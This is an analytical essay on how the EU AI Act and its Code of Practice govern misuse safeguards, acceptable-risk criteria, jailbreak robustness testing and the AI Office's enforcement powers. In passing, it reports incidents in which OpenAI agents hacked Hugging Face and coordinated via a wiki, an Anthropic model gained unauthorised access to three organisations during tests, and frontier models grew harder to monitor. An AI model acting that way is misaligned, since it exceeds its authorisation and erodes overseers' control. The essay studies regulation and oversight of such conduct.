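The Office normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider before any such request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. This is one way a measurable standard could emerge. For example, a provider might promise that its classifier will stop 99% of the attacks in an agreed test set. Officials could then establish a breach by running the test, without arguing about what "sufficiently robust" means.

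*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, had called for "significant improvements" to the draft in its consultation response (2026). The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under the regulation, the Commission can demand that evaluators get access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and that they be able to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that would record the Office's tests.

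In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. This power is the closest the rules come to a veto before release, but the Office would have to know about the problem in time, and it may not receive the Model Report until release day.

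WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It can normally fine a provider for up to five years after the conduct ended. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time in court.

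The Commission may reopen a closed case if the provider gave misleading information, if its measures prove ineffective, or if the systemic risks from the model change significantly. A new universal jailbreak for biological weapons could be such a change.

### Whose view of the risk prevails

Neither the Act nor the Code states whether the Office must accept any reasonable justification or may replace the provider's view of the risk with its own. The 2025 guidelines don't settle this, since they deal mainly with which models and providers have duties. The Commission's adequacy assessment of August 2025 doesn't settle it either, because the Commission judged whether the Code covers the Act's obligations and did not approve any company's acceptance criteria.

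The outcome of the assessment probably depends largely on what the Office and the provider disagree about. The invented chatbot's provider relies on safeguards that add 90 days to a novice's work. When it doubles its estimate of the yearly risk as a safety margin, the result is exactly at its limit of 2 in 10,000.

Suppose the Office's testers attack the chatbot and find that the safeguards add only 45 days. A novice who gives up after 120 days would then get as far as someone who spent 75 days with an unprotected model. If the chance of success rises evenly from 1 in 100,000 at 30 days to 9 in 100,000 at 120 days, it is 5 in 100,000 at 75 days. Ten such novices a year bring the yearly risk to 5 in 10,000. Doubled, that is 1 in 1,000, which is five times the provider's limit. The chatbot fails the provider's own test, so the Office has had to replace the provider's estimate with a better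 one but hasn't had to decide how much risk is tolerable.

The Office might instead accept the 90 days but object to the safety margin, for example because the provider's earlier estimates had proved far too low. Officials would then judge the reasoning by the criteria in Measure 4.1.

The Office would find it much harder to object only to the provider's limit. If officials accept every figure in the report but consider a yearly risk of 2 in 10,000 too high, they have to substitute their own tolerance for the provider's. The Commission would have difficulty justifying a fine, because it would have to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that explained its limit carefully and heard no objection from the Office for a year would have a good defence.

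Article 93 suits such a case better because it does not require the provider to be at fault. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about the risk, the Commission can request stronger safeguards even from a provider that did everything carefully. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine for that alone. The Commission can therefore impose its own view of the risk to some extent, but it must evaluate the model and request changes before it can fine the provider for disagreeing.

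A provider could challenge the decision in court. The EU courts usually defer to the Commission to some extent on complex technical judgements, though in the Tetra Laval merger case of 2005 the Court of Justice insisted on checking that the evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent. The Court has wider powers over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

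The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, issued by the EU Publications Office on 28 October 2026, is an example of how lawyers might fill gaps in the Code. It covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires providers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report considers the ordinary meaning of the measure's words, the surrounding text, related law, and the measure's purpose. It also applies the principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect, and compares the Code with practice in other safety-critical industries. Its detailed checklist for providers contains recommendations, not new duties.

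The same methods would help the Office interpret the word "acceptable". *Effet utile* favours a substantive review of a provider's criteria, since the duty to justify them would otherwise have no practical effect. Proportionality gives the provider an argument against demands that would be very burdensome and barely reduce the risk, but neither principle sets a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

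### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers about three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week, which is consistent with Mätzler's date.

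*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. But according to Euractiv, that many companies were asked about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

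Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Monitoring and external evaluation are important to misuse safeguards, but her list did not include how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

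The Commission hardened its tone on 11 September, after more reports about OpenAI's agents, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Regnier declined to say when OpenAI had filed its report about the wiki where its agents had exchanged messages.

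By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the formal replies are also insufficient, the Office will have met one condition for evaluating the models itself under Article 92.

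In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could begin that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not yet announced a decision that would show how it interprets "appropriate" or "sufficiently robust".

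Even a decision in these cases might not settle much about misuse, since no user was trying to do harm. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape from testing at all. Stanciuc's article cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption would be much less help to a provider whose released chatbot had a weak classifier, so the Commission could lose the argument over testing and still act against inadequate misuse safeguards.

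### Signatories and non-signatories

Under the 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to explain how they comply, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the Office knows less about what they do. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments the provider has made in a code of practice.

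A non-signatory's gap analysis has to address the Code's acceptance criteria, but the Code lets each company set its own. Meta, for example, could check whether its tiers are measurable, as the Code requires, but there is no official set to compare them with. The Office would then have to decide, as it does with a signatory, whether the company's idea of acceptable risk is good enough.

In August, informal contact with the Office seems to have mattered at least as much as signing the Code. According to Agence Europe, as cited by Cornelißen, the first requests went mainly to firms that were not yet in informal exchange with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories, and officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies told the Commission about their summer incidents before these became public. Both still received formal requests in the autumn.

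### Can the Office test safeguards itself?

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. KFGO reported in May that, according to a Commission spokesman, OpenAI was offering access but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Commission can now compel access, but it needs people with the skills to use it.

The Office had more than 140 staff in June, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary answer quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, The Next Web put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people.

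By a rough calculation, such a team could thoroughly attack only a few models itself. Suppose ten providers each release three systemic-risk models a year, and 40 officials spend all of their 220 working days on the 30 Model Reports. Each report would get about 290 person-days. A single red-team exercise of 2,000 hours, at the low end of what METR's template suggests for biological safeguards, would take 250 of those days. That would leave about 40 to cover cyber-attacks and the other systemic risks and to read the report. The officials also have to write guidance and handle incidents, which would reduce the time for testing further.

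The AI Office has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI on a three-year contract to monitor how AI might widen access to CBRN weapons. Its other members include SaferAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp, GovAI and SecureBio. SecureBio is adding existing evaluations, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's assessment framework. It will also develop new ones for threats that current tests miss, compare models with human experts, and build the infrastructure for running the tests.

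This work should help the Office check whether a provider has put its model in the right capability tier. How much it will help with safeguards is less clear, because SecureBio's description of its tasks covers what models can do but doesn't mention attacks on classifiers or refusals. FAR.AI's tests of four flagship models showed that it has expertise in such attacks, and the Office will need that expertise for Measure 5.1.

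The AI Office could also have trouble finding independent evaluators, because the field is small and most qualified evaluators probably have some connection to a provider. When the Commission appoints experts for an evaluation under Article 92, the implementing regulation requires it to consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. If the Office wanted SecureBio, which has worked with xAI, to evaluate a Grok model, it would have to consider any recent contract between them, and xAI could object.

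The Office can also draw on scientists outside the consortium. Its Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority to send one. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

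By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for cyber-attack risks, according to Cornelißen. ENISA's results could alert the Office to a problem. But Article 93 refers to an evaluation under Article 92, so the Office would probably still need to do its own evaluation before it could require stronger safeguards.

All these arrangements mostly assess safeguards at a single point in time, so they miss later changes. The Office is considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions include whether evaluators should see deployment logs and monitoring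 systems, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their findings.

Embedded evaluators could watch a provider change its safeguards and check whether it reassessed the risk first. They would also depend on the company for daily cooperation and might come to share its assumptions. The Office also raises this problem in its questions and suggests measures such as rotating individual evaluators and imposing a cooling-off period.

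*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to go further and place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Officials would then not need to rely on evaluators whom the provider might choose and pay. But the Commission's access under Article 92 is for a particular evaluation and has to suit that evaluation's objectives, so a permanent team would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law.

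### Judging by the provider's own definitions

Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but not enough. In her view, the Office enforces the rules using definitions that vary between companies and that it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and can then present these choices as technical necessities.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused tasks during capability tests, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This is cautious, but another company could do the opposite. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 20, it scores 60 under OpenAI's rule and 40 if refusals count as failures. If a tier started at 50, the choice of rule would determine which safeguards the model needs.

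In November, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, made a related complaint in an open letter to the European Council. They warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, they urged the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results and computing power, and to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market.

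The Commission has publicly responded to the broader criticism that the Act is too weak for current models. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In September, Regnier had said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and pointed to the Commission's power to evaluate models and require them to be safer. On that view, the Office doesn't have to rely on a provider's own account of anything important.

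This is a fair answer to disputes about facts, because Article 92 lets the Office run its own tests, count refusals as it thinks right and ignore the company's tiers. It is a weaker answer to Martino Lena's point about values, because the Office can't determine how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable from access to a model. It also assumes that the Office will evaluate models often, which is doubtful given its staff numbers.

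Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Providers would have to state what they chose at each point and why, but could still choose freely. She would add this to the next revision of the Code, and thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic while the technology is changing so fast.

The list would make it easier to spot a company whose choices are consistently more lenient than its competitors'. It may not go far enough for choices that the Office could standardise. For example, the Office could issue guidance that every provider should report test scores with refusals counted both ways, and this guidance would not go out of date with the next model. The Commission has been unwilling to name a figure for acceptable risk, but disclosure would at least let officials see when one company accepts a risk several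 times higher than another does and ask it why.

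## Does the Code regulate the process or the outcome?

Even after comparing providers' choices, the AI Office may have no figure for how much risk is too much. Its ability to act without one depends on whether the Code requires signatories to follow a procedure or to achieve a result. A provider that arrived at a weak safeguard through a careful procedure would comply if the Code requires only the procedure, but not if it requires a result.

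### Three kinds of rule

Regulators can try to make a restaurant's burgers safe in three ways. A process-based rule prescribes steps, such as keeping the centre of each burger at 70°C for two minutes, and a restaurant that follows them complies whatever the result. An outcome-based rule sets a required result, such as no salmonella when an inspector tests the burgers, and lets the restaurant decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the restaurant to work out where bacteria could survive in its own kitchen, set a limit for each of those points and follow the resulting plan.

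The term "management-based regulation" comes from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which contrasts it with "technology-based" and "performance-based" rules. Technology-based rules are a kind of process-based rule that prescribes particular equipment or techniques, while performance-based rules are outcome-based.

Prescribing steps works well when the regulator knows which steps are effective and firms are similar enough to use the same ones, while requiring results works well when someone can measure them reliably, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, Coglianese and Lazer showed that management-based rules can be effective when firms differ widely and regulators find results hard to monitor. In a later chapter in *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Starobin (2020) say an advantage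 of these rules is that firms can choose cheaper ways to reach the intended result.

The drawback is that policy discretion moves from the regulator to the firm, as Coglianese and Lazer (2001) wrote in their original working paper. They later added that this kind of regulation ties the regulator and the firm together much more closely than other rules do, partly because nobody is sure what "good management" is. The results are also uneven. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can do some good, but the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

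Misuse safeguards seem to suit a management-based rule because some providers publish their weights while others serve customers through their own filters, and because nobody can count the attacks a safeguard prevented. However, the Code's wording gives some support to all three descriptions.

### The Code as a process-based rule

If the Code regulates the process, a signatory that completes every step has complied, even if its safeguards turn out to be poor. CSET says the Code's chapters help providers "by detailing processes", and Microsoft, a signatory, calls its own framework a set of processes.

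Providers write the criteria for acceptable risk, but Measure 4.1 also requires them to justify how those criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. A purely procedural rule would only require them to set criteria and apply them. The justification requirement therefore weakens the argument that, because providers write the criteria, the Code can't hold them to any particular result.

Another premise, that the Code sets no performance level for safeguards, is true, but the law often requires a result without giving a number. EU food law forbids businesses to sell unsafe food, and a court can find that a burger was unsafe even if no regulation specifies how many bacteria it may contain. "Sufficiently robust" could work the same way, although courts have much less experience with jailbreaks than with unsafe food.

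Providers show compliance through documents, but a document can be evidence that a provider has met a duty without itself fulfilling that duty. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the safeguards and also to explain how they fulfil Measure 5.1, so Measure 5.1 must require more than a description of them.

Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk inside the company, lists four arrangements, such as giving a board committee the job of overseeing risk. A signatory that adheres to all of them, as appropriate for its risks, is "presumed" to have fulfilled the Measure. Measure 5.1 lists eight kinds of safeguard but contains no such presumption, even though the drafters knew how to write a rule that a company could satisfy by working through a list.

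Adhering to the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, as Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment confirms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both state that it does. Even if it did, a provider would get the presumption only by adhering to the Code, which includes having sufficiently robust safeguards.

### The Code as an outcome-based rule

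The opposite reading is that the Code requires safeguards that work and prohibits release until they do. The most direct support for this reading is Measure 5.1, which requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. This requirement applies to the safeguard itself, and a provider's diligence does not change whether a classifier stops an attack. The objection is that how much robustness is sufficient depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the provider defines.

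Measure 4.2 also supports the reading that the Code regulates the outcome, because it forbids a signatory to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable. But the reading is weakest here, because the Measure depends on what the signatory has "determined", so a signatory that honestly misjudges the risk still complies.

The Code comes closer to demanding a result from a provider that knows it has a problem than from one that believes it has none. Under the same Measure, a provider that finds a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, must take "appropriate measures to ensure" that the risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. This wording requires the risks to be acceptable, not just "determined" to be acceptable. However, taking appropriate measures to ensure a result isn't quite the same as guaranteeing it, and the provider must also make a new determination afterwards.

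The outcome reading also relies on Recital (i), which calls for purposive interpretation so that the Code remains effective as AI develops. That is a good reason to reject an interpretation under which paperwork would be enough. But the stated purpose is "systemic risk assessment and mitigation", and a provider can assess and mitigate risk without bringing it down to a particular level. A recital also cannot justify ignoring the word "determined" in a Measure.

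A provider can tell from Measure 5.1 what its safeguards must be able to do, but not how well they must do it. AI Frontiers welcomed the final Code for turning the Act's high-level requirements into "concrete standards", which is only partly right for safeguards.

### The Code as a management-based rule with a contestable outcome

The third reading combines parts of the other two. The provider analyses its own risks and states the result its safeguards must achieve. That statement then binds the provider, but the AI Office may reject it as inadequate. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call the government in such systems a "meta-regulator". Firms regulate themselves, while the government keeps the power to oversee whether they do so adequately.

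The reading depends on providers stating a result. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, but the tiers mainly concern what the model can do. Providers may express the result they expect of their safeguards only as a promise that the remaining risk will be "low" or "within acceptable levels", as in OpenAI's public summary. It would be hard to show that a company had missed such a target. The Office can ask for more than a promise this vague, because Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including the conditions under which that justification would fail.

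It also assumes the provider is bound by what it wrote. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement the processes and measures in their Frameworks, and Measure 1.3 makes them record any failure to do so. A company could avoid a commitment by rewriting its Framework, as Anthropic did with a threshold in its voluntary policy. Under the Code, the AI Office would see the change, and the company would have to justify the new criteria as it did the old ones.

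The most doubtful assumption is that the Office may reject a provider's criteria. No Measure explicitly gives it that power, and the Code contains no figure against which officials could check a company's limit. The Office has two other routes, though neither is easy. First, it can find that a provider whose justification fails has not done what Measure 4.1 requires. Second, because adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, it can ask whether the provider has mitigated the risk as Article 55 of the Act requires, regardless of the provider's criteria.

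Martino Lena is sceptical of arrangements like this, objecting that nobody compels companies to disclose their safety choices as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, since Measure 7.2 requires providers to explain how they decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions and give them to the Office on request. However, the public may see very little of either.

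### Four cases

The readings lead to different results in at least some of the following cases. The second column gives the most plausible answers based on the text, since the Commission has not yet decided a case on safeguards.

| Case | Does the provider breach the Code? | Process reading | Outcome reading | Management reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes every step, but the safeguard fails | Probably, under Measure 5.1, if the true risk was above its limit | No breach | Breach | Breach |
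| It skips steps, but the safeguard holds | Yes, under Measures 3.2 and 4.2 | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| It uses the best safeguard available, but its assessment shows too much risk, and it releases the model | Yes, under Measure 4.2 | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Its file is flawless, but its criterion is lax | Yes, under Measure 4.1, if it can't justify the criterion | No breach | Breach | Breach, if the AI Office can defeat the justification |

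The invented chatbot's provider accepts a yearly risk of at most 2 in 10,000. Its testers found that the safeguards add 90 days to a novice's work, which gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. The provider doubled that estimate as a safety margin, bringing it to the limit. Suppose the testers did everything Appendix 3 requires but missed an attack that was possible from the start, and the safeguards failed.

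If the attack cuts the delay added by the safeguards to 80 days, a novice who gives up after 120 days gets as far as someone who spent 40 days with an unprotected model. The same calculation as before then gives a yearly risk of about 1.9 in 10,000. The estimate was wrong, but the margin was large enough to keep the risk within the limit, so the safeguards were sufficiently robust. The provider still has to act once it learns of the attack, because the new estimate is 3.8 in 10,000 after doubling.

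If the safeguards add only 45 days, the yearly risk is 5 in 10,000, well above the limit even without a margin. The provider has not broken Measure 4.2, because it honestly determined that the risk was acceptable. But under the wording of Measure 5.1, its safeguards were not sufficiently robust, however carefully it tested them. The provider could reply that "appropriate" must mean appropriate given what anyone could have known at the time, and a court might agree. The dispute would matter less in practice than it seems, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act.

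Suppose a rival company skips steps in the process. It tests its classifier only with last year's jailbreaks, doesn't look for external evaluators and never determines whether the risk is acceptable. A year later, nobody has broken the classifier.

The company has breached Measure 3.2, which requires state-of-the-art evaluations under Appendix 3, and Measure 4.2, which required a determination before release, though a purely outcome-based rule would not have found it in breach. It might cite Recital (f), under which providers who "can demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means have advanced the state of the art. But it can't demonstrate a result that it never measured properly, and a year without incidents could mean only that no skilled attacker tried. Leaving the Code wouldn't help, because Article 55 itself requires adversarial testing.

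A provider that installs the best available classifier but still finds the risk too high would breach Measure 4.2 by releasing the model. The Code therefore isn't a technology-based rule. This case doesn't help to choose between the three readings, though, because even the process reading requires a provider to stop if it finds the risk too high.

Flawless documentation can accompany a lax risk criterion. Suppose another provider accepts a 1 in 100 chance each year that its model enables a biological attack with mass casualties. It measures the risk carefully, applies a generous margin, hires external evaluators and stays within its limit. If ten providers did the same and each model reached the limit, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be nearly 10%.

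The better view is that the provider has breached Measure 4.1, because it could hardly justify claiming that this criterion ensures acceptable risk. If the Code regulated only the process, there would be no breach. The AI Office would find a breach much harder to establish if the provider had set a limit of 5 in 10,000 and supported it with a serious argument. So the AI Office can contest the outcome, but the provider has the advantage whenever reasonable people might defend its position.

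The management reading fits the answers in all four cases, but that doesn't prove it correct. The answers about the failed safeguard and the lax criterion rest on the assumption that "sufficiently robust" and "acceptable" have some meaning independent of the provider's opinion. A defender of the process reading would dispute that assumption. The case of the skipped steps is stronger evidence because it depends on wording that nobody disputes, and it rules out a purely outcome-based Code. A Commission decision on a lax criterion would be the most informative, because the process and management readings differ most clearly there.

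### What changed between March and July 2025

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in March 2025, four months before the final text. The drafters changed the provisions on acceptance and mitigation considerably:

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What defines a risk tier | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes, expected harm, risk estimates or a combination | Capabilities, to which the provider may add other metrics |
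| The tier that every provider must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without appropriate safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Outside yardstick for the criteria | Best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or AI Office guidance, where available | None in Measure 4.1 |
| Form of risk estimates | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers, words or both |
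| After the provider finds the risk acceptable | It decides whether the remaining risk still warrants more mitigation | No further step |
| Safeguards | Proportionate and state of the art | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust |
| Condition for release | Provider must act if it deems the risk unacceptable | Provider may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable |

Several of these changes made it harder for outsiders to judge where a provider drew its line. Under the March text, an official could have asked whether a provider's criteria matched those an international expert body had endorsed. The provider also had to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome. An earlier version would have put tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the drafters dropped this from the third draft because it contradicted the same Measure, which let providers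 define tiers in different ways.

Other changes made the Code more demanding about results. The drafters required robust safeguards and tightened the condition for release. The March text set out what providers should do if they deemed a risk acceptable or unacceptable. Under the final text, a provider that has not concluded whether the risk is acceptable must not proceed.

Together, the changes suggest that the drafters wanted providers to achieve a real result but were unwilling or unable to set its level. This fits the management reading better than the others. It is only an inference, because the drafters didn't explain their changes in the final text as they had in the third draft. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute website, the chairs and vice-chairs mention only difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". A deletion could reflect pressure from companies,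 doubts about what the Act allows or a wish for a shorter text.

The drafters explained two earlier decisions, one of which concerned the security of model weights. In the third draft, they wrote that they had adopted "an outcome-based approach" to it in response to complaints that the rules were too prescriptive. Providers had to reach a defined security level, RAND's Security Level 3, but could choose their own tools. The drafters therefore had an example of an outcome-based rule, which they applied to theft but not to misuse.

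The drafters also removed the key performance indicators that earlier drafts had contained, although Article 56 of the Act mentions such indicators "as appropriate". Their usual reason was that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could score well without making anything safer. One indicator counted the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's capabilities, which a company could increase by assigning more engineers, whether or not they discovered anything. Removing it is consistent with caring about outcomes, since hours of work are a poor measure of them. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also listed avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" among its drafting principles, and said that providers should clearly understand how to meet each Measure. Measure 5.1 follows the principle on metrics but is far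 from clear about how providers can meet it.

The March draft gave companies more freedom in how they met the Code's aims, but asked them to show how they made their decisions. Readers disagreed about whether it focused on results or process, and both descriptions are fair. A summary by the legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) described a shift from prescriptive rules to "results-focused expectations". Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from the model-sharing platform, praised the Measure on acceptance criteria for enabling "more process transparency for release decisions".

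The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more critical, finding the safeguards in the third draft "considerably diluted" from the first. It observed that the Code largely drew on companies' existing practices, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from external assessment. If the Code largely follows existing practice, requiring companies to keep to their own plans will change little unless outsiders can challenge those plans. The loss of the external standard between March and July therefore matters more.

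### Should the Code put a number on the result?

ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of a computing society, wanted a more quantitative Code. Commenting on the second draft, it proposed defining risk tiers by a harm's likely frequency and severity, as is usual in operational and cyber risk management. The final Code requires providers to estimate both, but not to define tiers by them.

The first argument for not quantifying the outcome is that data on biological misuse is lacking, so a legal limit on its probability would be falsely precise. Companies could meet the limit by adjusting their assumptions, and officials would have no better figures to correct them with.

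A limit on something easier to measure would avoid that problem but create others. If the Code required every classifier to stop 95% of dangerous requests in a standard test, the figure would be too strict for a model that knows little about pathogens and might be far too lenient for one that could guide a novice through the whole process. Companies would train their classifiers on the test and have little reason to go beyond 95%. The number might also stay in the Code for years while attacks improved. With a standard like "sufficiently robust", the required level rises with the danger of the model, without any amendment to the Code.

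The Code is not allowed to add to the Act's obligations, so a strict numerical limit might also be open to legal challenge as a new obligation. Companies that were willing to sign a flexible text might have refused to sign one with such a limit.

The case against management-based rules here starts from Coglianese and Lazer's argument that such rules make sense when firms differ and results are hard to monitor. The final result, fewer attacks, is hard to monitor. But FAR.AI's tests of four flagship models showed that an intermediate result, resistance to a known set of attacks, is not. With perhaps 5 to 15 providers, testing all of them this way would be a much smaller task than inspecting every restaurant in Europe.

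Attackers can also choose which company's model to use. A management-based rule that gets most factories to pollute less does some good, even if a few ignore it. But if nine AI companies have excellent safeguards and an equally capable tenth has poor ones, people who want help with a weapon can use the tenth. Safety from misuse therefore depends heavily on the weakest provider, which is where a system that lets each company set its own standard is least reliable. Coglianese and Nash found that management-based strategies are too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental policy, and that unreliability is even more worrying for biological weapons.

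The lack of a number has a cost for companies too. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. His complaint was general, but it fits Measure 5.1 quite well. A provider can't know before release whether officials will accept its idea of "sufficiently robust". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes a similar point from the other direction, finding that the Code gives too little operational guidance on turning its requirements into risk management that works. (The paper attributes quantitative risk indicators and unacceptable-risk thresholds to the Code. Those were features of the third draft, so the final text gives even less guidance than the paper assumes.)

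The objections to a number apply much more strongly to a single figure that decides everything than to a minimum. EU food law again combines the two approaches. It requires food businesses to analyse their own hazards and set critical limits that separate the acceptable from the unacceptable, which is very close to what Measure 4.1 requires of AI companies. But it also sets its own microbiological criteria. For many foods, salmonella must be absent from 25-gram samples, whatever the company's plan allows. Food that passes this test can still be unsafe, but a business can't use a well-written plan to excuse a failed test.

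A similar minimum for models that could seriously help with a biological attack might require that no published jailbreak, or simple combination of published jailbreaks, reliably defeats the safeguards. The AI Office would have to keep the test current and keep part of it secret so that companies couldn't train on the answers. Each provider would still have to show that its safeguards were good enough for its own model, and nobody would need to set a legal figure for the probability of an attack. A company whose safeguards fail against attacks that anyone can look up would fall short of this minimum, even if its own criteria allow such failures. The minimum wouldn't settle whether a yearly risk of 2 or 5 in 10,000 is acceptable.
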